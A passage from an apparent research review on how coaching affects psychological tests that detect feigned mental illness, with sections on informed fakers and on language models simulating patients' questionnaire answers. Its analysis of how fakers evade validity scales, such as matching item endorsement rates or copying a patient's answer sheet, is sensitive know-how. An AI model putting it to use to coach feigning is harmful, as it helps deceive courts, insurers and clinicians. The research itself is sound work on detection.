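By this estimate, F misses more than half of the fakers it would have detected without coaching, and Fp misses about one in seven. But F is much better than Fp at detecting uncoached fakers, so the two scales perform about equally after coaching. The main argument for using Fp with coached fakers is therefore that it misclassifies fewer patients, which is also a reason to use it with uncoached fakers.

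Coaching seems to have weakened the amplified scales more than Fp. Aparcero and her co-workers analysed seven MMPI-2 measures, including Ds and the Obvious-Subtle index, and describe Fp as the least affected by detection-based coaching and slightly better than the others at detecting people who had received it. If so, Ds and the Obvious-Subtle index each lost more than a tenth of their effect size and ended up below 1.29. The F–K index presumably weakens along with F, since it subtracts K from F. Effect sizes with coached fakers ranged from 0.89 to 1.95 across the measures, so all of them still worked.

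It is not clear why F is so much more vulnerable than Fp. Perhaps a warning mainly makes people avoid answers that sound disturbed. Four of Fp's items come from the Lie scale, and a cautious faker who wants to look honest might still claim improbable virtues. This would make Fp harder to evade for a reason unrelated to rare symptoms.

The choice of comparison group is another possible explanation. In the 2003 meta-analysis, replacing healthy people with patients reduced F's effect size by 45% and Fp's by 15%, which is close to the pattern here. If studies of detection-based coaching used patients more often than other studies did, coaching would appear to reduce the effect sizes when the harder comparison was responsible. Aparcero and her co-workers examined the control group's influence on the results, so they were at least aware of this problem.

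Fp's resistance to coaching is at least consistent with Hawes and Boccaccini's pooled results, in which coaching barely weakened NIM, the rare-symptom scale on the Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI).

### Learning the symptoms of an unfamiliar disorder

An average effect size doesn't show which answers coaching changed. Brand and colleagues compared how 53 patients with dissociative identity disorder and 144 students faking it answered individual MMPI-2 items. The 77 coached students had taken a course in abnormal psychology, read a book or watched a film about a woman with the disorder, read accurate information about it online, and passed a quiz on its symptoms. The other 67 knew about the disorder only from popular media. Each semester, the most convincing faker won $50.

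The table gives the percentage of each group that endorsed items on several themes. The figure for persecutory delusions is an average across five items, and the figure for rejecting the law is an average across two.

| Theme | Patients | Coached fakers | Uncoached fakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destructiveness | 76% | 73% | 51% |
| Dissociation (F scale) | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Dissociation (Fb scale) | 62% | 83% | 65% |
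| Lack of family support | 60% | 84% | 52% |
| Pervasive fear | 49% | 84% | 63% |
| Persecutory delusions | 6% | 35% | 52% |
| Rejecting the law | 3% | 23% | 52% |
| Cruelty to loved ones | 2% | 30% | 47% |

The coached students endorsed self-destructiveness and one of the dissociation items about as often as the patients did, while the uncoached students endorsed them too rarely. But on fear, family support and the other dissociation item, the coached students exceeded the patients' rates by more than 20 percentage points, and the uncoached students came closer. Knowing that a symptom belongs to the disorder led many coached students to claim it even though a large share of real patients do not, which is the mistake amplified scales are designed to detect.

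Coached students also remained much more likely than patients to claim things that patients rarely report. They were about six times as likely as patients to endorse an item about persecutory delusions, compared with nearly nine times for uncoached students. If a scale had ten independent items with these endorsement rates and flagged anyone who endorsed three or more, it would flag 2% of patients, 96% of uncoached students and 74% of coached ones, so coaching would help about one student in five escape detection.

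These figures slightly overstate how well the unlikely items work, because Brand and colleagues selected the items that these same 53 patients endorsed least. Another group of patients would have endorsed some of those items more often. The coached and uncoached students also differed less in knowledge than those labels suggest, averaging 9.5 and 8.4 correct answers on the ten-question quiz.

Information about symptoms may matter less when the disorder is familiar. Most people can already name several symptoms of depression, so a list adds little to what they would have claimed. Adult ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) is also familiar, and students sometimes feign it to obtain stimulant drugs or extra time in exams. Edmundson, Berry and colleagues compared students coached on ADHD symptoms with students given no additional information in *The effects of symptom information coaching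 on the feigning of adult ADHD*. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that knowing the symptoms does not make fakers harder to detect.

### What a warning changes

Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching on the Structured Inventory*, separated the components of coaching more carefully than most researchers. They asked 224 Spanish students to imagine that a traffic accident had left them anxious and depressed, and that they had mostly recovered but still wanted compensation. One group received only this scenario. Others also received a description of typical symptoms, a warning that an expert could detect exaggeration, both, or a detailed explanation of how symptom validity tests work. They compared the students with 58 patients in treatment for anxiety and depression after real traffic accidents, nearly all of whom had met the criteria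 for acute stress disorder.

Everyone took the SIMS, in which most items describe extreme, bizarre or atypical complaints. They also completed two ordinary questionnaires, the Beck Depression Inventory and the Beck Anxiety Inventory, each with a maximum score of 63.

| Group | Average SIMS score | SIMS above 14 | SIMS above 16 | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 22.0 | 89% | 78% | 23.7 | 32.2 |
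| Symptom information | 18.6 | 98% | 89% | 22.5 | 30.4 |
| Warning | 19.0 | 82% | 59% | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| Symptom information and warning | 19.7 | 80% | 69% | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| Explanation of validity tests | 16.6 | 78% | 58% | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| Genuine patients | 8.7 | 17% | 10% | 20.9 | 24.8 |

Symptom information made the students slightly easier to catch. The warning and the explanation of validity tests made them harder to catch, particularly with the higher cut score, which missed about four in ten students in each of those two groups. With about 45 students in each group, small differences mean little. At the lower cut score, for example, the test caught 40 of the students who had only the scenario and 35 of those who learned how validity tests work.

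The depression and anxiety scores changed more. Students without a warning scored higher than the patients on both questionnaires, especially for anxiety. Every group given a warning or an explanation scored lower than the patients on both. Students who learned how validity tests work scored 6.9 for depression, two standard deviations below the patients, even though they were trying to seem depressed. On the SIMS, the same students scored almost two standard deviations above the patients.

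Coaching completely removed the excess of ordinary complaints but left an excess of unusual ones. On a test designed only to detect too many depressive symptoms, these students would have seemed less suspicious than the patients. The Beck questionnaires are not validity scales, though, and a broader amplified scale might have detected exaggeration that they missed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fakers always exaggerate ordinary complaints.

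It also shows that, to succeed, a faker has to look ill as well as evade the validity scale. An assessor who saw a depression score of 6.9 would have little reason to recommend compensation for depression. Edens and colleagues studied successful fakers in 2001 and found that they tended to report fewer symptoms than other fakers, avoid bizarre symptoms and draw on their own experiences.

The effect sizes in this study are misleading if one reads them without the detection rates. For the SIMS, Cohen's d was 1.62 with the scenario alone and 1.95 with the explanation of validity tests, which seems to show that coaching made the fakers easier to detect. But d depends on the spread of scores as well as on the gap between averages. With the scenario alone, the gap was 13.3 points and the typical standard deviation was 8.2:

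d = 13.3 / 8.2 = 1.62

After the explanation, the gap shrank to 7.9 points, but the students' scores became much more alike, so the typical standard deviation fell to about 4.05:

d = 7.9 / 4.05 = 1.95

The students' scores had moved closer to the patients', and more of them fell below the cut score. In a meta-analysis of effect sizes, this would count as an improvement in the test.

Puente-López and colleagues also cite a 2014 review of the SIMS by van Impelen and colleagues, which found that warning people made the test less sensitive but, oddly, that the loss was about a third smaller when people also knew about psychopathology. The Spanish results fit this pattern at the higher cut score, which caught 59% of the students who had only a warning and 69% of those who also had symptom information. At the lower cut score there was practically no difference. Perhaps people who are given a list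 of symptoms claim some that they would have left out if they had only been warned.

### Fakers with training or experience

Clinicians and trainees know far more about a disorder than a student who has read a page about it. In 1997, Bagby and colleagues asked clinical psychology interns and psychiatric residents to fake schizophrenia on the MMPI-2. The trainees claimed fewer symptoms than untrained fakers would, but could not reproduce the profiles of real patients. Their training had probably taught them to recognize schizophrenia in an interview, but not how patients answer hundreds of true-or-false statements.

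A 2011 experiment with the MMPI-2-RF extended this work to major depression, schizophrenia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Untrained psychology undergraduates faked one of the three disorders, as did a more sophisticated group with advanced training in psychopathology or personal experience of the disorder. The researchers compared both groups with patients who had one of the three diagnoses. The sophisticated fakers had symptom profiles closer to the patients' and were less likely to be detected, but the validity scales still identified most of them. Fp-r, the rare-symptom scale, separated fakers from patients best for all three disorders and at both levels of sophistication.

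The sophisticated group did better than the undergraduates without having the validity scales explained to them, so knowledge of a disorder is not always useless to someone faking it. Extensive training and personal experience may teach what a short list of symptoms cannot, such as which complaints go together and how strongly patients express them. Some of the trained participants may also have learned about validity scales in their courses, in which case they had both kinds of knowledge.

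Another group of researchers tried to give fakers a sense of what patients are like. They recruited 31 students who had been through a traumatic event in the previous three years but showed no sign of post-traumatic stress disorder. The students attended a lecture on the disorder and watched a 20-minute video in which trauma survivors described their symptoms. They all passed a quiz that required a score of at least 90%. The researchers also told them about the validity scales and offered a chance of winning $50 for avoiding detection. They compared 29 of these students with 23 others who had the disorder and answered honestly.

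On the MMPI-2, the fakers still scored well above the students with the disorder on F, Fb, Fp and Ds, so both unlikely and amplified scales were still somewhat useful for telling the groups apart. But the usual cut scores missed most of the fakers. On the PAI, none of the three feigning measures reliably separated the groups. The researchers thought that the PAI's questions had a more obvious purpose, and that its graded answers made it easier to fake with restraint than true-or-false answers do.

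Every faker in that experiment had both kinds of coaching, so the results cannot show what the video contributed. The genuine group was also small and not in treatment. Patients in clinics tend to score higher on the validity scales, so fakers with the same preparation would probably have been even harder to distinguish from those patients.

In a 2019 study that Boskovic and colleagues cite, actors watched videos of people talking about trauma, then faked post-traumatic stress disorder on the Self-Report Symptom Inventory. This questionnaire, which mixes genuine symptoms with plausible-sounding false ones, detected 89% of the actors. An actor's ability to imitate a patient's voice and manner may help little on a questionnaire.

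### Fakers on memory tests

Easy memory tests catch fakers who don't know how well real patients do on them, so explaining the tests should help fakers more than describing the symptoms of brain injury.

Jelicic and colleagues tested the effect of coaching in 2011 with 90 people, mostly students at Maastricht University. Thirty answered honestly. Thirty faked the effects of a head injury after reading about its symptoms, and thirty did the same after also receiving a short explanation of how validity tests detect faking. Everyone took the SIMS and the TOMM, the memory test with 50 line drawings. The table shows the percentage of fakers each measure detected.

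| Measure | Symptom information | Symptom information and explanation of tests |
|---|---|---|
| TOMM, second trial | 87% | 80% |
| TOMM, repeat after 20 minutes | 97% | 80% |
| TOMM, failing either of these | 97% | 87% |
| SIMS | 93% | 86% |

The explanation reduced detection on every measure, but the reduction was statistically significant only on the repeat trial, where it amounted to five people (29 caught without the explanation, 24 with it). Combining tests made it much harder to avoid detection. Only two fakers passed every test, and both had received the explanation.

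The study had no uncoached fakers, so it cannot show how much either group gained from coaching. It also cannot show how well the tests separate coached fakers from patients, because the honest participants were all healthy. Neither test misclassified any of them, but some people with severe cognitive impairments would fail, as Jelicic and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe their explanation of the tests as somewhat superficial, since it covered only the general idea.

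The researchers suggest that tests which catch students should work even better on real fakers, who often have less education. But real fakers may also have much more to gain, months to prepare and a lawyer to advise them. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters more.

Other studies of memory tests mostly agree that explaining the tests to fakers hurts detection more than explaining the symptoms does. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* summarizes earlier research in which most measures detected fakers relatively easily if they were uncoached or had only been told about symptoms. Those who also received a warning and hints about the tests were quite successful at avoiding detection. One exception is a 2004 study by Powell and colleagues, in which the TOMM caught 93% of fakers who had been told about symptoms and 96% of those who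 had been told about the test.

Coaching also made no clear difference to results on the visual search test described in *The Development of an Embedded Figures Test for the Detection of Feigned Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder in Adulthood*. Three groups of students were given different information and asked to fake the disorder, and their results did not differ significantly. All three groups made more errors than real patients, which suggests that they overestimated how much the disorder impairs performance on that task.

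### The case that symptom information does more damage

One finding contradicts most of this evidence. According to Boskovic and colleagues, Crişan and colleagues found in a 2021 meta-analysis of neurocognitive testing that coaching about symptoms harmed detection significantly more than coaching about tests did.

The difference between questionnaires and memory tests might explain part of the conflict. The 2021 analysis covered the MMPI-2, a questionnaire, and a list of symptoms does not tell people which answers are rare. Information about brain injury may also describe what patients can still do. If a faker learns that patients with head injuries usually recognize familiar things, that fact is also a clue to how the TOMM works. The two kinds of coaching are therefore harder to separate for memory tests.

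But this cannot be the whole explanation, because part of the conflict is within research on cognitive tests, where Jelicic's experiment and the earlier memory research support the opposite conclusion.

Inconsistent labels for coaching are another likely cause. In Jelicic's experiment, the group given symptom information was also warned that at least one test was designed to detect faking. Boskovic and colleagues likewise told all their fakers not to overdo it. If meta-analysts classed such groups as having had only symptom coaching, they would attribute the effect of the warning to the symptom information. When Puente-López and colleagues separated the two, the warning reduced detection but the symptom information did not.

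Boskovic and colleagues divided 193 students among three tests: the SIMS, the Self-Report Symptom Inventory and the 29-item Inventory of Problems. On each test, some students answered honestly and others faked depression after reading about its symptoms. Some of the fakers also received links to two websites about depression. The researchers thought this extra reading might either help the fakers leave out false symptoms or make them exaggerate more, because searching for health information can make people more anxious about their health.

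The students with the links scored slightly lower on all three tests, but not significantly so, and the tests detected both groups satisfactorily. The researchers conclude that the tests remain sensitive when fakers have been coached. The detection results support this, but the study had no uncoached fakers and so cannot measure the effect of coaching. It shows only that two websites added little to the information and warning that everyone already had. With between 16 and 25 fakers in each group, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

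Detection also depends on which condition people fake. Boskovic and colleagues cite a study by Grant and colleagues in which the SIMS detected only 36% to 52% of students faking depression or ADHD, depending on the cut score. Those students had symptom information and a warning. The SIMS detected 93% of Jelicic's students who had both, but they were faking a head injury, and the SIMS has sections on memory loss, neurological impairment and low intelligence. People who fake depression may recognize many of the items in those sections as irrelevant. An experiment with 265 students who faked schizophrenia, post-traumatic stress disorder or generalized anxiety likewise found that the effect of coaching on several MMPI-2 and PAI scales depended on the disorder.

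Even detection-based coaching sometimes has no visible effect. In an experiment with the MMPI-3, 304 people faked depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, about half of them after learning about both the symptoms and the validity scales. The researchers compared them with 169 patients who had one of the two diagnoses. Coaching did not appear to change the results. Cut scores below those in the manual seemed to work better for both coached and uncoached fakers. The coaching may have been too brief to help, or the uncoached people may already have been cautious, since anyone who volunteers to fake symptoms on a psychological test can guess that it might check for faking.

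The word "coaching" covers anything from one sentence of warning to years of clinical training. The strongest coaching in these experiments explained the principle behind the tests, described the disorder or gave people a chance to watch patients. The researchers do not report telling anyone how often genuine patients endorse each item, or which answers tend to occur together.

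## What can a test still detect in someone who knows how patients answer?

Participants in the coaching experiments were not taught how often patients endorse each item. A faker who knew these rates could avoid most of the mistakes that validity scales pick up. Exactly how much the faker knew would determine what a test could still detect.

### Four levels of knowledge

The table sets out four levels of knowledge, each of which includes those above it.

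| What the faker knows | What this weakens | What should still work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The names of the symptoms | Improbable symptoms and erroneous stereotypes, slightly | Nearly every strategy | Coaching experiments |
| That the test checks for exaggeration | Number and severity of complaints, obvious symptoms, the stranger rare symptoms | Ordinary-sounding rare symptoms, symptom combinations, patterns across scales | Coaching experiments, in part |
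| The endorsement rate of each item | Every scale that simply counts answers | Some symptom combinations and patterns across scales | Analysis only |
| How patients' answers go together | Every strategy that uses answers alone | Comparison with behaviour, records and other informants | Mathematical proof |

A list of real symptoms can correct a few of a faker's false beliefs, but it gives the faker no reason to claim less. This may be why such lists barely affected detection in most of the experiments.

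A faker who expects to be checked has a reason to hold back. His restraint makes him harder to detect with the amplified strategies and with rare symptoms that sound like traps. He will also report fewer odd combinations of symptoms, even if he hasn't learned which pairs are odd. If he endorses each ordinary symptom independently 80% of the time, he will report both symptoms in a given pair 64% of the time. If he cuts the rate to 40%, he will report both only 16% of the time.

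Endorsement rates are harder to come by, but some are public, including those for F-r and Fp-r from the 2017 study of 438 inpatients. How much they would help a faker is a matter of analysis. A scale that counts yes answers has an average score equal to the sum of its items' endorsement rates:

average score = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If fakers say yes to each item as often as patients do, the two groups have the same average score on any scale that counts yes answers, whether its items are rare symptoms, stereotypes or ordinary complaints.

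Their scores may still be spread differently. Suppose a scale lists 20 ordinary complaints, half of patients endorse each one, and the average correlation between items is 0.3. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of patients' totals is

20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 33.5

which gives a standard deviation of 5.8. A faker who decides each answer separately, as if tossing a coin, has a variance of only 5 and a standard deviation of 2.2. Such fakers would cluster around a score of 10, and a high cut score would flag more patients than fakers.

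Knowing how often patients endorse one set of items also helps less with another set. If the developer replaced the items, the faker would have to guess which new ones patients seldom endorse.

### Matching each item but not the pair

In an invented example, 40% of patients report one symptom and 40% report another, but only 3% report both. Fakers who know the two individual rates and match each independently would report both symptoms 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

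| Answers | Patients | Fakers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 3% | 16% | 5.3 |
| Only the first | 37% | 24% | 0.65 |
| Only the second | 37% | 24% | 0.65 |
| Neither | 23% | 36% | 1.6 |

Neither item alone identifies him, because he endorses each exactly as often as patients do. But if fakers of this kind and patients are equally common, someone who reports both symptoms is about five times as likely to be a faker as a patient. If a test had ten such pairs, each independent of the others, and flagged anyone who reported both symptoms in at least two of them, it would flag 49% of these fakers and 3% of patients.

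Existing symptom-combination scales may not contain the right pairs for detecting an informed respondent. In 2014, Rogers, Robinson and Gillard built one from the SIMS, using 13 pairs of items that were strongly correlated among people told to feign and uncorrelated among genuine patients. Edens, Truong and Otto later examined it in three archival samples in *Classification Accuracy of the Rare Symptoms and Symptom Combinations Scales* (2020). Such pairs detect feigners whose answers to the paired items are correlated. They would fail against someone who matches each symptom's rate independently, because his answers are uncorrelated too. If 40% of patients report each of two unrelated symptoms, 16% report both, and he has the same 16% chance of reporting both.

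To detect someone who knows how often patients report each symptom, a test developer needs symptoms that patients report together much more or less often than chance would predict. Suppose half of patients report low mood, half report loss of interest, and 45% report both. Only 10% of patients then report one without the other, but 50% of fakers who match each rate independently would do so. The gap between persecution and hypervigilance scores on the Personality Assessment Inventory relies on such a link.

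Pairs of common symptoms that patients hardly ever report together are probably scarce, because severe illness tends to make most symptoms more likely at once. Some apparent examples could come from mixing two groups of patients. If half of patients have a disorder in which 76% report the first symptom and 4% the second, and the other half have a disorder with the reverse pattern, the overall rates are 40% for each symptom and 3% for both. But a patient with both disorders might honestly report both symptoms. Rogers's typical case has at least two major disorders, so false positives could be common.

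A real faker would also notice some of the links between answers. If 40% of patients say they sleep well and 60% say they sleep badly, someone who matched each rate independently would contradict himself 48% of the time, by saying yes to both or no to both. A real faker would get obvious links like this one right and miss some of the others, so the 16% in the example is probably too high for most pairs.

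### Answers that are too typical

Someone who knows the endorsement rates but takes the test only once might give the most common answer to every item. On each item, that is the safest choice. But suppose a test has 20 independent items and 80% of patients give the more common answer to each. The share of patients who give it to all 20 is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%

If even a quarter of informed fakers gave the common answer throughout, a completely typical answer sheet would have a likelihood ratio of about 22. The lack of any unusual answer would be suspicious, even though no single answer was. This ratio is calculated rather than observed, and it depends heavily on the assumption that patients' answers are independent. If their answers are correlated, more patients will give the common answer throughout, and the ratio will be lower.

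The faker can also evade the check easily by adding a few uncommon answers. A psychologist who used the check would sometimes have to tell a court that a patient's symptoms were suspicious because they matched the textbook. That argument could be statistically sound if good data showed how rarely patients are so typical, but a patient with textbook symptoms would find it very hard to rebut.

Rogers's proposed strategy of "close approximations" tests whether someone reports symptoms that resemble genuine ones but aren't, rather than whether their answers match patients' answers too well. His example is the Malingering Probability Scale. Mind Resources, a test vendor, describes it as having scales for post-traumatic stress, schizophrenia, depression and dissociative disorders, and a large parallel set of "pseudo" symptoms. In an invented example, a genuine item might be "Loud noises make me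 jump", and its pseudo counterpart "Loud noises make my vision blur".

A person with a rough idea of the disorder may endorse both statements, because both sound like the effects of trauma. The strategy may work well on someone who has read a short list of symptoms, since partial knowledge makes the false version more believable. It should fail against someone who knows that patients rarely endorse the false version. According to Mind Resources, some of the validation research had prisoners and people without a disorder take the test once honestly and once while faking. That design measures how well such people guess what patients would say, so it provides little evidence about someone who already knows.

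### The limit

Now suppose that fakers get the combinations right as well. Let x stand for a complete answer sheet, P(x) for the probability that a patient produces it, and Q(x) for the probability that a faker does. Together, the probabilities of all possible sheets make up the joint distribution of a group's answers. If fakers have the same joint distribution as patients, then Q(x) = P(x) for every sheet that either group can produce, and the likelihood ratio is always

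Q(x) / P(x) = 1

No scoring method can get round this. Any method with a cut score divides the possible sheets into those it flags and those it does not. Let A be the set it flags. Then

sensitivity = Σ Q(x) = Σ P(x) = false positive rate

where both sums cover every sheet in A. The method catches fakers at exactly the rate at which it misclassifies patients. That holds for a count of rare symptoms, a rule about pairs or a formula that weighs hundreds of answers at once. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people are faking and a test flags 10% of each group. It flags 15 fakers and 85 patients, so 15% of those flagged are faking, which is the same share as in the whole group. Moving the cut score changes how many people it flags but not that share.

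A faker who comes close to this match leaves the test only a small advantage. For any method of flagging answer sheets,

sensitivity − false positive rate ≤ ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

where the sum covers all possible sheets. In the example of a single pair, the right-hand side is half of 13 + 13 + 13 + 13, or 26 percentage points. A psychologist could reach that figure by flagging everyone who reports both symptoms or neither, which would catch 52% of the fakers and misclassify 26% of the patients. But small errors add up over a long test. With ten pairs, flagging people who report both symptoms in at least two of them already gives a difference of 46 points.

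A faker could match patients' answers this closely by copying the answer sheet of a patient chosen at random, without understanding why the answers go together. A questionnaire with 567 true-or-false items has 2⁵⁶⁷ possible answer sheets, but the faker does not need to know the probability of each. If many fakers copied the same sheet, the match would fail, because that sheet would turn up far too often.

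Conroy and Kwartner (2006) note that some of the more effective malingerers have had the symptoms themselves, or still have them. A person who has recovered from severe depression can try to answer as they would have done while ill. Their memory may be imperfect, but it includes how the symptoms fitted together. Only testing can show whether a language model can produce equally realistic answers.

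### Looking ill enough to benefit

The proof assumes that fakers are content to answer like patients in general, but most want something that only fairly ill people get. In his training slides, Rogers challenges his audience to pass for an inpatient, which means appearing both severely impaired and genuine. A faker who copied a random patient might look entirely genuine but not ill enough to get what they want. Someone who must report a lot of illness to succeed may therefore still stand out on an amplified scale, however well informed they are.

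Norton and Ryba (2010), in *Investigation of the ECST-R as a Measure of Competence and Feigning*, give an example of how hard it can be to look unfit for trial without being suspected of feigning. The ECST-R (Evaluation of Competency to Stand Trial-Revised) is an interview that assesses whether a defendant can take part in a trial, and it includes scales that screen for feigning. Students coached to feign incompetency took the interview, as did students who answered honestly. According to Randolph (2018), in *Evaluation of the ECST-R ATP Scales*, the written coaching focused on psychotic symptoms. The screening scales flagged 92% of the coached students. Many of these students also showed normal functioning or only mild impairment on the competency scales, so they did not look unfit for trial.

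The 92% is much weaker evidence than it appears, because 45% of all the people flagged were honest. If the two groups were about the same size, the scales flagged roughly three-quarters of the honest students, and a faker was only about 1.2 times as likely as an honest student to test positive. The developers deliberately set these cut scores low so that few feigners would escape further assessment. The students' failure to look incompetent is more relevant to the argument. But coaching on psychotic symptoms doesn't necessarily teach people what makes a defendant unfit for trial, and an informed respondent would know that as well as the symptoms.

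Students faked incompetence more successfully in a 2009 experiment by Springman and Vandenberg. Among 92 undergraduates, both coached and uncoached fakers scored as significantly more impaired than honest students on competency measures. Randolph reports that the coaching included advice not to endorse overly bizarre items. The ECST-R's feigning scales still flagged 97% of the fakers, but they also flagged 47% of the honest students. Both experiments compared fakers with students instead of incompetent defendants, so neither shows whether a faker who looked unfit could be distinguished from someone who really was.

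The main objection to the argument from severity is that a faker who claims to be severely ill should be compared with severely ill patients, who report just as much. On the invented severity scale from earlier, ordinary patients call 6 symptoms unbearable on average, and more distressed patients average 10. Suppose an insurer pays only people who call at least 14 symptoms unbearable, and every faker reaches that number.

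| Compared with | Patients who reach 14 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 2.3% | 44 |
| More distressed patients | 15.9% | 6 |
| Patients ill enough to qualify | 100% | 1 |

A faker who copied the answers of a random patient from the last group would be indistinguishable from that group on every other scale. Raising the cut score would not help, because it would exclude equal shares of fakers and of patients who deserve the payment.

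The best comparison group is genuine applicants. If half of them reach 14, a score of 14 or more has a likelihood ratio of 2. If mildly ill people seldom apply for a payment meant for severe illness, the ratio will be closer to 1. An amplified score can therefore help detect an informed faker only where many genuine applicants are less ill than the faker needs to appear. A student who wants extra time in exams may need to report only moderate difficulties, which leaves little exaggeration for an amplified scale to detect.

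### Evidence beyond the answers

The proof covers only what is on the answer sheet. Let y stand for something the psychologist learns elsewhere, such as a medical record. If fakers and patients produce the same answers equally often, the combined likelihood ratio becomes

Q(x, y) / P(x, y) = Q(y | x) / P(y | x)

where Q(y | x) is the probability of finding y for a faker who gave answers x, and P(y | x) is the same probability for a patient. All the evidence now comes from whether the outside information fits the claims. Suppose that 30% of patients who report severe, long-standing depression have no earlier record of treatment, compared with 80% of fakers who give the same answers. The lack of a record then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, even though the answers themselves have a ratio of 1.

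Rogers points out that a person feigning mental illness has to invent a believable onset and course, as well as a set of related symptoms. The M-FAST screening interview has a scale for symptoms that begin or end suddenly, because severe mental illness usually develops gradually, as Randolph explains. But these questions still rely on the person's own account, and someone who knows how patients describe the course of their illness can give matching answers. The account becomes a separate check only when the psychologist compares it with something the person doesn't control.

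A test may still detect a mismatch between the symptoms a person reports and their behaviour during the interview, which the reported-versus-observed strategy compares. Knowing how patients fill in a questionnaire does not teach someone to behave like a patient, though a faker may be able to do both. Longer observation on a hospital ward, where staff can report how the person behaves at meals and at night, would be harder to prepare for than a single interview.

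Comparisons of this kind are among the criteria for feigned cognitive impairment that Slick, Sherman and Iverson published in 1999. The criteria include discrepancies between test results and a person's observed behaviour, documented history and descriptions by other informants. Rogers found that researchers often leave these comparisons out. On average, studies used only 1.8 of the 5 criteria based on test results and 1.1 of the 5 based on self-reports. He also regards many of the criteria as subjective. The difficulty is greater for mental disorders, and he asks what objective findings a person's complaints could contradict.

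Records and informants have their own weaknesses. A doctor's note that a patient hears voices may only repeat what the patient said. A husband or wife may share in the compensation and so have a reason to support the claim. Many people with genuine disorders have never sought treatment, so a lack of records does not show that someone is feigning. Someone who once had an illness and fakes a relapse will have authentic records of the earlier illness.

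Records are most useful when they settle a question that the symptoms leave open. A person who was already depressed before a traffic accident may truthfully report the depression and falsely blame it on the accident. This is not feigning, because the symptoms are real. A doctor's note that recorded the depression a year before the accident can expose the false claim, which a symptom questionnaire cannot detect.

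## Can a language model reproduce the answers of genuine patients?

Language models can describe mental disorders well, but the models researchers have tested do not fill in questionnaires as patients do. Their answers include nearly every typical symptom at a moderate level, and answer sheets from one model are far more alike than those from real people. Most of this evidence comes from models given only a short description of the person to imitate. Training on patients' own answers might work much better, but nobody appears to have tried it.

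### Describing an illness and acting it out

*A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering* (2025) examined what ChatGPT 3.5 could tell a would-be malingerer. Researchers asked it 15 questions about mental illness, malingering and the insanity defence, five times each, and three forensic psychiatrists rated every answer. Of the 225 ratings, 80% were "accurate", 14% "partially accurate" and 6% "inaccurate". The psychiatrists agreed most about the answers on typical and atypical psychotic symptoms. The rare-symptoms strategy assumes that fakers lack this kind of knowledge.

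The chatbot was worse at playing a patient. It could produce single symptoms of schizophrenia on request but could not combine them convincingly. When it played a patient with disordered thinking, it explained that "sometimes the words trip over each other, like dancers with too many partners". A real patient would be more likely to speak in a disordered way without noticing.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, and the psychiatrists rated its answers without a scoring guide. Nobody in the study took a feigning test, so the study cannot show whether the advice would help someone feign symptoms. No published experiment appears to have tested people after they prepared with a chatbot.

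Newer models also describe illness well. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024) reports that GPT-4's account of depression agreed closely with standard questionnaires. But a model can relate symptoms to one another correctly and still be unable to answer as a particular patient would.

### From caricatures to uniform patients

Researchers worried about stereotyped simulations before they studied simulated patients. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) treated a simulated person as a caricature if the answers differed recognisably from the model's default ones and exaggerated the traits associated with that kind of person. They found GPT-4 highly susceptible to caricature in simulations of political and marginalised groups, and on general, uncontroversial topics.

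Later work on opinion surveys found that simulated respondents also vary too little. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models complete 68 items about work. The models usually got the direction of relationships right, but their answers were too coherent and covered too little of the scale. A simple classifier could tell each model's answers from the employees' almost perfectly.

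*The Average Patient* (2026) summarizes three studies from 2026 that found similar problems with simulated patients. Keough compared simulations of 120 demographic groups with national data and found that the models overestimated depression scores for most groups. Haase and colleagues simulated patients with eating disorders, whose scores bunched at the top of the scale and did not preserve the order of severity. Shen and Han gave depression and anxiety questionnaires to four models and found that most of the depression items worked differently than they do in people.

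### How models fill in a depression questionnaire

*The Average Patient* compares 17 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with real respondents item by item. The researchers used the PHQ-9, which lists nine symptoms of depression, each rated from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a maximum total of 27. They asked each model to play people with mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, and to complete the questionnaire 100 times at each level. In half of those runs, they first warned the model that such questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration.

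The real answers came from 41,714 adults in an American health survey. The researchers compared each simulated patient only with people who had the same total, so that differences in severity would not hide differences in which symptoms made up the total. The table gives results for totals from 15 to 24, with ranges across the 17 models.

| Measure | Real respondents with the same totals | Models |
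|---|---|---|
| Answers of "not at all" | 10–15% | 0–4.5% |
| Answer sheets reporting all nine symptoms | 22–32% | 60–99.7% |
| Average difference between two answer sheets | 7.0–8.0 points | 0.8–2.4 points |

The last measure is the sum of the differences, item by item, between the answers of two people with the same total score. By this measure, people's answers varied 3 to 8.6 times as much as the models' answers.

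The models also differed from people in which symptoms they rated highest. The rank correlation between a model's item averages and people's ranged from 0.43 to 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Most of the survey respondents were not psychiatric patients, even if their totals suggested serious depression. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 2,359 older adults in rural China who were entering a trial of depression treatment. These patients' answers varied 3.2 to 8.2 times as much as the models' answers. Across nine comparisons covering anxiety, obsessions, trauma, eating disorders and other complaints, the models' answers varied less wherever there were enough to judge, by a factor of 1.5 to 11.

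Low variety can be seen only across a group of answer sheets, and a psychologist usually sees just one. A sheet reporting all nine symptoms is only about two to four times as likely to come from one of these models as from a real person with the same total. A classifier that weighed every possible answer to every item did far better. Given one simulated and one real sheet, it would pick out the simulated one at least 97% of the time. But the researchers could train it on many sheets from the same model, whereas a psychologist would not normally know which model a claimant had used or what the claimant had asked it to do.

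### Why the answers are so alike

The researchers' explanation is that a model gives each item the answer typical of the named condition and severity. They call this the average-patient hypothesis.

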